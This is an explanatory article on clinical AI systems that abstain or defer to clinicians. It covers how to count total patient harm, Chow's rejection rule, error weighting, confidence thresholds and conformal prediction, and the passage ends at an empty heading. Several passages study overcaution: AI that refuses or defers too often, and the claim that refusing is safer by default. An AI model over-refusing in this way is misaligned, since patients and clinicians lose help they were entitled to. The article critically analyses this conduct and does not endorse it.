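# Clinical AI that abstains or defers: how to tell whether it makes patients safer

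## What it means for a clinical AI to hold back

Clinical AI is software that reads scans, estimates risks from hospital records or answers medical questions in conversation. Most of it uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Some of these systems abstain, meaning that they give no answer on some cases. An abstention is a deferral if the case then goes to a clinician to decide. Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. Developers hope that it keeps a system's worst guesses away from patients. Whether patients come to less harm depends on what happens to the unanswered cases, which is much harder to measure than the system's error rate.

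Take a man of 32 who is badly short of breath and wheezes when he breathes out. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, give this record as a sample of what they put to several language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model receives his age, his sex, those two symptoms and a list of possible diagnoses, which runs from a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) to whooping cough. Asthma would be a sensible guess. But a severe allergic reaction can produce the same two symptoms, and it needs adrenaline within minutes. A system in this position has several options:

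- It can answer "asthma".
- It can answer "asthma" and add a warning that two symptoms are thin evidence. This still counts as an answer.
- It can ask for a missing fact, such as whether he has had attacks before or has just eaten something unusual.
- It can defer, and leave the diagnosis to a clinician.
- It can tell him to go to an emergency department now.

A system doesn't need a diagnosis to send the patient to emergency care, because it can have good grounds to treat the case as urgent even when it is quite unsure of the cause. If it names asthma and stops there, it risks what doctors call premature closure, which means committing to a diagnosis or to advice before the information supports it.

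Most tests of abstention give the model only two choices, to answer or not. Yang and Wu object that this groups cases that one more question might settle with cases that need a clinician, although the right next step differs.

### Why a system might have no good answer

Sometimes the input is unusable, as when a photograph of a mole is blurred. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that AI can still attach a reliable-looking result to such a picture. A dermatologist with the patient in the room can look at the skin, but one who receives only the blurred file can do little more with it than the software can. Requesting a new photograph is therefore better than deferring the file, which would waste the specialist's time.

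A sharp photograph can also be unlike those the system was trained on, because the lesion is of an uncommon type or the clinic has bought a new camera. Such a case is called an out-of-distribution input. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare the system's uncertainty about these inputs to a physician's uncertainty about a patient with a unique presentation. More information about the patient may not help much, since the system had few similar cases in its training data. A clinician can often help if she has seen the condition before, though a lesion that is rare in the training data may well be rare in a family doctor's practice too. Developers can help later patients by adding such cases to the training data.

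The wheezing man illustrates missing information, where one more fact about the patient may be enough and either the system or a clinician can get it. The results so far, however, don't show that asking is a safe default. Yang and Wu built their test from 50 synthetic patients and revealed each patient's record in four stages. The model Qwen asked for more information 105 times when part of the record was still hidden, and Yang and Wu compared the fact it picked with one drawn at random from the same record. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 68% of the time with the fact it picked and 57% with the random fact, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce. It made a correct diagnosis 44% of the time with its own pick and 38% with the random fact, a difference well within chance, and the share of its diagnoses that were correct was no higher. The fact it picked seems to have made Qwen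 more likely to answer without making it clearly more accurate. Qwen also asked for more information in half of the cases where the record was already complete, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

Some cases also divide experts or leave a single expert unsure. In the interview study *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who look for melanoma described how they use AI. Highly experienced clinicians remained unsure about a small number of cases after applying their own judgment, and they took these to the AI for a second opinion. A system that defers its hardest moles to such clinicians may be handing back the cases they wanted its help with.

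When experts genuinely disagree about a case, more data can resolve the disagreement only if it is of a new kind, such as a biopsy or a second look in three months. Kompa and colleagues make a related distinction between noise in the measurements, which more data cannot remove, and uncertainty about which model or settings fit best. Expert disagreement also makes the system harder to evaluate, because there may be no agreed answer to compare with the AI's or the clinician's.

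### Who decides, and what safety means in each case

In some hospitals, AI only advises and a clinician decides every case. When the AI holds back, the clinician gets no advice, or only part of it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied such an arrangement in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, for patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD are its common causes, and a patient can have all three at once. The AI scores each cause from 0 to 100. Under selective prediction, the clinician might see scores for pneumonia and COPD, but for heart failure see only a message that the model defers to the clinician.

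The reason to hide a score is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) reports earlier findings that doctors in intensive care often go along with an AI they regard as reliable even when their own judgment points elsewhere. The article describes a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compares a system's confidence with the evidence for it. If the confidence is too high, the system flags the mismatch and requests specific tests or recommends a specialist. In this arrangement, the clinician's decision should be measured, because a doctor can prevent harm by overruling a wrong score or cause it by reading a missing score as "probably not heart failure".

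*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which the AI handles most cases autonomously and defers only the uncertain ones. This is attractive because it saves labour, and medical images arrive in large numbers and slow readings delay care. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) argues that deferring only where an expert would do better reduces the number of cases experts must review, while keeping more oversight than a fully autonomous system would have.

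However, no human reviews the cases where the AI is confident, so a confident mistake reaches the patient unchecked. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a method that marks out a "Gray Zone" of cases for human review. Researchers applied it to two cancer-screening algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Under the strictest safety requirement, the algorithm with the better headline performance figures was less safe.

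When the AI talks directly to a patient, there may be no clinician to defer to. Deferring then means advising the patient to see someone, and the outcome depends on whether the patient goes, how soon, and whether anyone is available. The wheezing man could read "I can't assess this" as permission to wait until Monday. On the other hand, a chatbot that sends every cough to an emergency department wastes patients' time and money and lengthens the queue for people who are really ill. So any assessment of safety here has to include what the patient does after the conversation. DeBonis reports in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a profile of the critical-care pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora, that language models do not admit uncertainty by default, although interventions can improve this.

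### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers. If the unanswered cases go to clinicians, their share is the deferral rate. Selective risk is the system's error rate among the cases it answers. In one version of their test, Yang and Wu gave Qwen 200 partial or complete records and allowed it only to answer or abstain. It answered 105 correctly and 32 incorrectly, and abstained on 63. Its coverage was 137 out of 200, or 68.5%, and its selective risk was 32 out of 137, or about 23%.

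When a clinical AI holds back more often, the answers it does give are usually more accurate, but fewer patients get one. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* compares four levels of caution in using a model that forecasts whether symptoms will remit in patients with a first episode of psychosis. At the lowest level, the clinician uses every forecast. At the next, the clinician ignores forecasts the model labels "unsure", and at the highest, the clinician uses only the most certain ones. Accuracy tended to rise with each level, while the number of patients who got a usable forecast fell.

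How well a system chooses which cases to defer depends largely on calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty of them are correct. A system that defers based on confidence must be well calibrated for each condition separately, and an overall average can hide poor calibration on one of them. For example, a skin classifier that is well calibrated on common moles but overconfident on a rare cancer will fail to defer the cases that most need deferring. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), summarising earlier research, states that such uneven calibration makes abstention actively harmful for under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

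The underlying difficulty in judging these systems is that an AI can make fewer errors by abstaining without helping patients. If Qwen had abstained on all 200 records, it would have made no errors, but clinicians would still have had to diagnose every patient without its help. The problem is harder to spot when a system abstains less often, because one that answers 70% of cases and gets few of them wrong looks good.

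Kompa and colleagues describe a standard way to discourage blanket abstention during training. The model receives a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and some amount α between 0 and 1 for an abstention. If α is zero, a model that abstains on every patient gets a perfect score. A sensible α therefore has to reflect the burden and harm of leaving a case unanswered, including the wait, the clinician's time and the clinician's own mistakes. They vary from clinic to clinic and have to be measured, because mathematics can't supply them.

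A high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety. KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), an opinion piece, draws on a *Nature Medicine* study in which UpToDate Expert AI, a clinical question-answering tool, reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions, far more than general-purpose models did. The piece counts this in the tool's favour, and it may be right. But the 19% figure alone does not show whether the tool would have got those questions wrong, or what the people who asked them did next. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in business, makes the general point that a deferral rate cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

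### Is deferral a safeguard in itself?

Kompa and colleagues argued for abstention in 2021, when four of the most cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no means of abstaining. They consider the ability to say "I don't know" necessary for safe clinical use because it gives a clinician the chance to seek a second opinion or collect more data, as doctors do with each other. Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria go further in *Principles to guide clinical AI readiness and move from benchmarks to real-world evaluation* (2026), which Jabbour and colleagues cite as calling deferral to humans a "first-class safety mechanism".

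Jabbour and colleagues think this framing assumes too much, and they conclude that nobody should treat selective prediction as a default safeguard. They base this on an experiment in which clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI.

Part of the dispute is about what "first-class" means. It can mean that designers should plan for deferral from the start and test it like any other component, and Jabbour and colleagues' results don't contradict that. It can also mean that deferral makes a system safer wherever somebody adds it, but that claim looks wrong. It assumes that a deferred case returns to the clinician as if the AI had never existed, and that the clinician has the time and skill to handle it. Yang and Wu, whose experiment involved no clinicians, also warn that inappropriate deferral could delay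 care or add to clinicians' workload.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. A deferral system could therefore leave patients worse off if it prevented some unnecessary treatments but caused an equal number of missed ones.

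## Counting harm over every patient, answered or not

To find out whether deferral helps, a hospital has to add up what goes wrong for all its patients, including those the AI passed to someone else:

**Total harm = harm from the AI's errors on answered cases + harm from clinicians' errors on deferred cases + harm from deferring itself**

Researchers who train systems to defer use a sum of the same form. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) add the AI's expected loss on the cases it keeps, the expert's expected loss on the cases it hands over, and a fixed penalty for each handover. Without the expert's loss, the sum would omit the outcomes of patients whose cases the AI hands over.

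Errors by either the AI or clinicians harm patients. Where no human reviews the AI's confident answers, an error may go unnoticed for months, but a missed tumour is just as serious when a clinician misses it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) counts both kinds of error by measuring errors in the final decision, whoever made it. In its case study, a model predicts whether a river is dangerously warm for salmon and an expert reviews some of the days, but the same calculation applies to patients.

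Deferring itself causes harm through delay, extra tests and workload. The deferred patient waits longer and may have a biopsy that a prompt correct answer would have made unnecessary. The clinician does the extra work, which also harms other patients by taking time away from their scans. In many breast screening programmes two people already read every mammogram, and *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes this as hard to sustain given a worldwide shortage of readers. If the weight of a false alarm already includes the needless biopsy, listing the biopsy again as an extra test would count the same harm twice.

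Scoring an unanswered case as zero harm is also a mistake. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on medical consultations, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 10,000 patients take a test and 2,000 of them are ambiguous cases. The AI errs on 25% of the ambiguous cases and 3.75% of the clear ones. Clinicians err on 20% of the ambiguous cases and 5% of the clear ones, perhaps because their attention slips when most scans are normal. Working alone, the AI would make 500 + 300 = 800 errors, and clinicians would make 400 + 400 = 800. They are equally accurate overall, but the AI does better on clear cases and clinicians do better on ambiguous ones, which makes a useful division of labour possible.

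| Policy | Cases deferred | AI errors | Clinician errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Defer 2,000 at random | 2,000 | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous | 2,000 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Defer the 2,000 ambiguous and 4,000 clear | 6,000 | 150 | 600 | 750 |

Random deferral sends clinicians about 400 ambiguous and 1,600 clear cases. The AI's errors fall by a fifth, from 800 to 640, because it answers a fifth fewer patients. Clinicians make 160 errors on the deferred cases, so the total is still 800 and patients are no better off. A report that gave only the AI's errors would show an improvement.

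Deferring the ambiguous cases helps, because clinicians get 400 of them wrong and the AI would have got 500 wrong. If the hospital also defers 4,000 clear cases, the AI's errors halve, from 300 to 150, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that. But clinicians make 200 errors on those 4,000 patients, compared with the 150 the AI would have made, so 50 more patients get a wrong decision than if the hospital had deferred only the ambiguous cases.

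So far the example assumes that deferral has no drawbacks and that the clinicians' error rate is known, and the benefit is sensitive to both assumptions. Deferring the ambiguous cases prevents 100 errors if clinicians err on 20% of them. If they err on 25%, they make 500 errors, which brings the total back to 800 and eliminates the benefit. Yu, Liu and Zhang prove more generally that deferring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on that group. In their river data, the AI was right on about 93% of the deferred days, so deferring to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

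A hospital therefore needs to know how often its clinicians err on cases after the AI defers them. It can't use their overall accuracy instead, because deferred cases are usually harder than average. It also can't use their accuracy from before the system was introduced if being told that the AI has no answer changes how they decide.

The other break-even point is how much harm each deferral can do before it cancels the benefit of deferring. Deferring only the 2,000 ambiguous cases prevents 100 errors, or one per 20 deferrals. The benefit disappears if the delay, tests and workload from 20 deferrals together do as much harm as one wrong decision. Deferring 6,000 patients prevents only 50 errors compared with answering everyone, or one per 120 deferrals, so far less harm per deferral would cancel its benefit. If 50 deferrals do as much harm as one error, the total harm is equivalent to 740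 errors when deferring only the ambiguous cases, 800 when answering everyone, and 870 when deferring 6,000 patients.

Evaluators can easily overstate how much deferral is justified if they ignore clinicians' errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives a break-even cost of human review by dividing the cost-weighted automated errors avoided by the share of cases deferred. The paper gives a separate expression for reviewers who make mistakes, but the break-even formula leaves those mistakes out. Here it would give 500 avoided errors over 2,000 deferrals, or 0.25 per deferral. If clinicians err on 20% of the deferred cases, they make 400 errors themselves, so the real figure is 0.05.

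### Chow's rule

The rule behind these numbers comes from work on machines that read print, which can reject a blurred character instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights in advance to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the resulting rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

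*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for a choice between two answers. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of 0.2, the machine should say "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, say "no" when it is below 0.2, and reject everything in between. It rejects when its chance of error is more than 20%, because guessing would then have a higher average loss than rejecting.

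A rejected character has one fixed price in this scheme. A deferred patient doesn't, because the clinician who takes the case may also be wrong. For a single patient, and counting every error as 1, the comparison is:

- If the AI answers, the expected harm is the AI's chance of error.
- If the AI defers, the expected harm is the clinician's chance of error plus the cost of deferring.

The system should therefore defer when the AI's chance of error exceeds the clinician's chance of error plus the harm added by deferring. Total harm is the sum of the harm to each patient, so choosing the less harmful option for each patient minimizes the total.

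In the example, deferring an ambiguous case is worthwhile if 0.25 is greater than 0.20 plus the penalty for deferring, so the penalty must be below 0.05. Deferring a clear case is never worthwhile, because 0.0375 is less than 0.05 even before any penalty is added. The rule therefore gives the best policy in the table and that policy's break-even point.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that this is the same as rejection with a fixed penalty if the human is equally reliable on every case, and explain why that usually isn't so. An AI for melanoma may be poor at recognising tumours without pigment and learn to pass them all to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should answer despite its uncertainty. In other diseases the doctor may be so good that the AI should defer even when it is fairly confident. They conclude that developers should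 train and evaluate the whole pipeline, including the human. Human reliability also changes over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to compare the AI with the expert's chance of being right at that moment.

Chow also showed in 1970 how quickly the benefit of rejecting more cases falls. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, on a graph of the machine's error rate against its rejection rate, the slope at each point equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the machine would have made about twenty errors on the next hundred cases it rejects, compared with about five at a threshold of 5%. But clinicians also make errors on the rejected cases, and subtracting these can make the net benefit negative, as it does for the 4,000 clear cases.

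Yu, Liu and Zhang show that when reviewers can take only a limited number of cases, the best policy ranks cases by how much deferring each one is expected to reduce harm, then defers from the top until reviewers reach their limit. The policy stops earlier if deferring the next case is not expected to reduce harm, so a hospital should not defer more cases just to use spare capacity.

In practice, nobody observes these probabilities directly, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong. Small mistakes near the threshold add little error, however. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which deals with one model passing cases to another, finds that a wrong choice adds expected error in proportion to the gap between the two error probabilities. In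 the example, needlessly deferring one clear case adds only 0.0125 of an error, but the policy does this 4,000 times, which adds 50 errors.

### Why errors need weights

The table weights all errors equally, which is wrong for most medical decisions. In cancer screening, a needless recall means another appointment, some frightening days and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer can mean a death that earlier treatment would have prevented.

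Weighting errors by their harm can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the 800 errors from answering everyone consist of 100 missed cancers and 700 needless recalls, and the 700 errors from deferring the ambiguous cases consist of 160 missed cancers and 540 needless recalls. Deferral has prevented 160 recalls and added 60 missed cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as ten recalls, answering everyone does harm equal to 1,700 recalls and deferral does harm equal to 2,140, so the policy with fewer errors does more harm. The two policies do equal harm when a missed cancer counts as about 2.7 recalls. The split is invented, but an increase in missed cancers is plausible, since Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding the AI's advice pushed clinicians towards undertreatment.

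Weights also change which cases the system should defer. Yu, Liu and Zhang give a missed danger a weight of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "danger" prediction only when that chance is above 33%, so the two need different confidence thresholds. They chose the weights for illustration and repeated the analysis with a miss weighted anywhere from 1 to 500, a sensible precaution for anyone unsure of the weights.

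An AI can account for the weights without deferring anyone, by raising the alarm at a lower probability. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the formula that Singh and colleagues use puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. An evaluation should compare deferral with an AI adjusted in this way, because otherwise deferral gets credit for an improvement that changing the threshold alone would have produced. In the river study, the adjusted AI had a loss of 0.596 units a day with no human review. Two hand-designed deferral policies sent 55% and 75% of days to the reviewer and still did worse, at 0.814 and 1.244. A policy based on Chow's rule did better than all three, at 0.416.

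### Who sets the weights

Patients and professionals differ widely in how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered 72 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two versions of a bowel scan. One version found one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms per additional cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The researchers told participants that about one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel, so the typical patient accepted eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found.

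Putting 4,250 false alarms per extra cancer straight into the harm sum would be a mistake. It was the highest number on offer, and 27 of the patients still accepted it after the interviewers had gone over the harms again. For polyps, which are far more common than cancers and usually less serious, the median patient accepted only 22 false alarms per extra detection. But the same answers are much closer when expressed as a loss of specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears), at 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. Some participants may have been reacting to the percentages or the pictures more than to the number of false alarms per cancer.

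A larger British survey produced a much lower ratio. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people to choose between screening programmes with different numbers of deaths prevented, missed cancers, false alarms and other outcomes. Respondents gave one missed cancer about as much weight as ten false alarms, and one death more weight than a hundred false alarms. The ratio is lower partly because this survey listed deaths separately, so the weight on a missed cancer did not have to include the risk of dying from it. People choosing between the bowel scans presumably had that risk in mind. Anyone who borrows a weight from a survey needs to check what it includes.

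The average also obscures differences among the participants. About two-thirds cared mainly about preventing deaths and would probably have chosen screening even if it brought only harms. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms the way the harm sum requires.

Hospitals often leave the choice of threshold to clinicians. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which developers show the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce and how many true cases it would catch, and the team then picks one. This makes good use of clinicians' knowledge of their own workload, but they are less reliable judges of what patients want. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* reports that physicians often predicted that patients would prefer no colorectal screening when the patients preferred to have it.

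Institutions have their own reasons to weigh errors differently than patients do. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives an example from a medical facility's perspective, in which a false positive has only a small negative value because it seldom costs the facility or the clinician much. A false negative can be costly, partly because the risk of lawsuits raises insurance premiums. A patient who has an unnecessary operation after a false positive would probably consider the error more serious than the facility does.

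Payers, by contrast, may prefer fewer tests because they pay for each one. Boone and colleagues note that when the US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid decided not to reimburse the bowel scan, they did not consider that patients might value the extra detections despite more false alarms. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that patients and clinicians have also sued private insurers over automated decisions about authorising care, arguing that opaque algorithms unjustly deny it.

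Averaging everyone's weights doesn't solve this. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe a short 14-year-old boy who might gain a couple of centimetres from growth hormone, or nothing. The boy may think the chance is worth two years of daily injections, the doctor may worry about rare side effects, and the insurer may disagree with both. Yu and colleagues call the values of competing parties fundamentally incompatible, and warn that a group's vote may not reflect any one member's preferences.

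Each party can reasonably supply the part of the weighting that it knows about or is affected by. Patients live with both missed cancers and needless recalls, so they have the best claim to say how one compares with the other, once they have heard what each involves. Clinicians can supply the facts, such as how much a three-month delay worsens the outlook. The service has to set the weight given to workload, because extra review for one patient takes time from others. Someone accountable to the public, such as the body that runs a screening programme, should then fix the weights before the results are in and publish them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal for labels that would show how a model behaves on value-laden test cases, including where its choices match those of most insurers but not most patients. A deferring system's label could also list its error weights.

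Disagreement about weights matters only if it changes which policy comes out best, which can be checked by recalculating with each party's weights. In the cancer example, a payer who counts a miss as two recalls would prefer to defer the ambiguous cases, and patients who count it as ten would prefer that the AI answer everyone. Calculation can't determine which of them is right, but the hospital may be able to make deferral acceptable to both, for instance by having a second clinician check deferred patients before anyone sends them home. If that prevented the 60 additional misses without adding many recalls, both the payer and the patients would prefer deferral, provided that preventing those errors was worth the second clinician's time.

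## How a system decides when to hold back

Chow's rule compares the AI's chance of error with the clinician's. Nobody knows either chance for a new patient, so developers estimate both from past patients whose diagnosis has since become clear. The simplest methods estimate only how likely the AI is to be wrong. More elaborate methods limit certain errors, or also estimate how likely the clinician is to be wrong.

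### A confidence threshold

Most diagnostic AI gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and developers treat the highest one as the system's confidence. The system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and defers if it doesn't. To choose the threshold, a developer runs the system on held-out patients, whose records played no part in training, and counts the errors at each candidate value. With 1,000 held-out patients, the (invented) counts might look like this:

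| Threshold | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 850 | 51 | 85% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 28 | 70% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

A hospital that will accept errors on at most 3% of answered cases would pick a threshold of 0.9. The true error rate could still be above 3%, because ten errors in 500 answers are compatible with a rate of about 3.6%. Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by chance, so the developer should check it on a new group of patients.

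A confidence threshold needs the system to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *OmniMed-Jev* illustrates this with two models that are wrong equally often. Only one lowers its confidence on the cases it gets wrong, so only that one helps anyone decide which cases to re-examine. Good calibration is not strictly required, because if a system reports 90% whenever it is right 80% of the time, a developer who counts errors can set the threshold higher to compensate. Calibration is also not enough. A system that is right on 70% of patients and reports 70% for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

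A simple confidence threshold fails when the system is confidently wrong. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, consider such thresholds problematic because deep neural networks, the layered models behind most medical image AI, tend to be badly calibrated. Developers can rescale the probabilities to match observed frequencies, but this lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers together, so it does little to separate them.

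### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also train several models on the same task and defer when they disagree. Liu and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each of several diagnoses, starting each network from different random values. They measured disagreement by entropy:

**Entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)**

Here P(c) is the share of networks that vote for diagnosis c, and the sum runs over the possible diagnoses. If all 50 networks agree, the entropy is 0. If they split 45 to 5, it is about 0.33. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two diagnoses. The system defers every patient whose entropy is above a threshold.

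This worked well for finding heart attacks in hospital discharge summaries. Liu and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of true cases the system finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. A perfect system scores 1. A single network without deferral scored 0.74. Deferring the 51% of patients on whom the networks disagreed most raised the score on the remaining patients to about 0.90.

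The method barely worked on other tasks. When the networks looked for chronic illnesses in insurance records, they were unanimous on 86% of patients, so the method could defer at most 14%, and F1 rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. On chest X-rays, all 50 networks agreed about every patient, but they were far from always right. A single network scored 0.84 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and only 0.63 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Networks that learn from the same images can learn the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Buyers of such a system should ask how often its models disagree.

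A system needs a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data, because its confidence doesn't reliably fall on them. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* describes stress tests of four medical vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. The models gave confident wrong answers when the image was corrupted, the text was garbled or the question didn't match the image.

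A detector for unfamiliar inputs examines the image or record itself. It measures how far the new case is from the training cases, for example from the most similar ones, and the system abstains if that distance is above a cutoff. The developer might set the cutoff so that the detector flags 5% of ordinary cases. This fixes the false-alarm rate for familiar patients but doesn't show how many unfamiliar patients the detector will catch. It may flag a scan because of a harmless change in the machine's settings and let through a rare tumour that looks like a common one. COMPOSER, a sepsis-warning system, uses this type of check before it issues an alert.

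### Conformal prediction

With the methods described so far, a developer picks a cutoff, counts errors and hopes that future patients will be similar. Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee, though a narrower one than it first appears. The system returns a set of candidate diagnoses instead of a single one, and the set contains the true diagnosis for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which works with any model and needs no retraining.

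Suppose a hospital has 19 past patients with sudden breathlessness whose diagnoses are now certain. It runs the AI on each of them and notes the probability that the AI gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be true. Sorted from high to low, these are:

0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.31, 0.22, 0.06

The rest takes three steps:

1. Turn each probability into a score, 1 minus the probability, so that a high score means the AI was badly wrong. The scores run from 0.03 to 0.94.
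2. Take the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here n is 19 and α, the permitted rate of failure, is 0.1, so the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score is 0.78.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.78, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.22.

If the AI gives the wheezing man a probability of 0.58 for asthma, 0.25 for a severe allergic reaction, 0.12 for COPD and 0.05 for everything else, his set contains asthma and a severe allergic reaction. A single threshold of 0.5 would have produced only "asthma".

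The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19, his score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 patients are ranked together. The set leaves out his true diagnosis only if his score is above the 18th-lowest of the original 19, which happens in at most 2 of the 20 positions, or 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a bad AI, but the sets it produces are so long that they are useless.

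In conformal prediction, "coverage" means this 90%, but elsewhere in research on abstention it means the share of cases a system answers. The term "inclusion rate" avoids the confusion.

Some systems give each patient a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that 90% of the sets contain the correct one. Such a system can answer when the set contains one diagnosis and defer when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and the system may be wrong more often for the patients it diagnoses. Suppose 40 patients in 100 get a set with a single diagnosis. The guarantee allows ten wrong sets in the hundred, and all ten could be among those 40. The AI would then be wrong for a quarter of the patients it diagnoses while still meeting its guarantee.

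The same thing can happen to a group of patients. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%. The sets contain the correct answer for everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so the inclusion rate is still 90%. They point out that a guarantee for every individual patient is impossible in general. A hospital can give each group it cares about its own 90% guarantee by running the procedure separately for each, but this requires enough past patients in every group. If a group has fewer than nine, the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list, and the only safe set is the full list of diagnoses.

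The 90% guarantee is an average over all the groups of calibration patients (the past patients used to set the cutoff) that the hospital might have drawn, but a real hospital draws one group and uses the cutoff it gives for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on microscope images of colon tissue. With ten calibration images, 19% of the draws gave an inclusion rate below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at about 200 images. For the 19 breathless patients, a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates implies about one chance in twelve that the cutoff works for fewer than 80% of future patients. They suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

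A set of possible diagnoses can include the true one and still lead to a harmful action. The set "melanoma, harmless mole" is correct for a patient with melanoma, but she still comes to harm if the system books her for routine follow-up. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore count how often a patient with a severe condition would get a harmful action. Their method builds the sets with an extra penalty for such actions. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, it reduced these errors from 4.68% of severe cases to 0.54%. It also led to more caution elsewhere, which raised the average loss from 0.391 to 1.181 on a scale that the researchers had set with clinicians. Always taking the safest action would have given an average loss of 2.935.

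Li and Yu also show how hard it is to guarantee a low error rate for rare diseases. Their skin-image data had 42 calibration cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and the system made no harmful choice on any of them. They still would not certify an error rate below 5%, because after correcting for the number of policies and groups they had tested, they could only rule out a rate above 21.6%. Even a single test at the usual 95% confidence would have needed 59 cases without an error. A vendor's report of "no missed cancers" in a few dozen patients is therefore weak evidence that the system rarely misses them.

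### Capping false calls among selected patients

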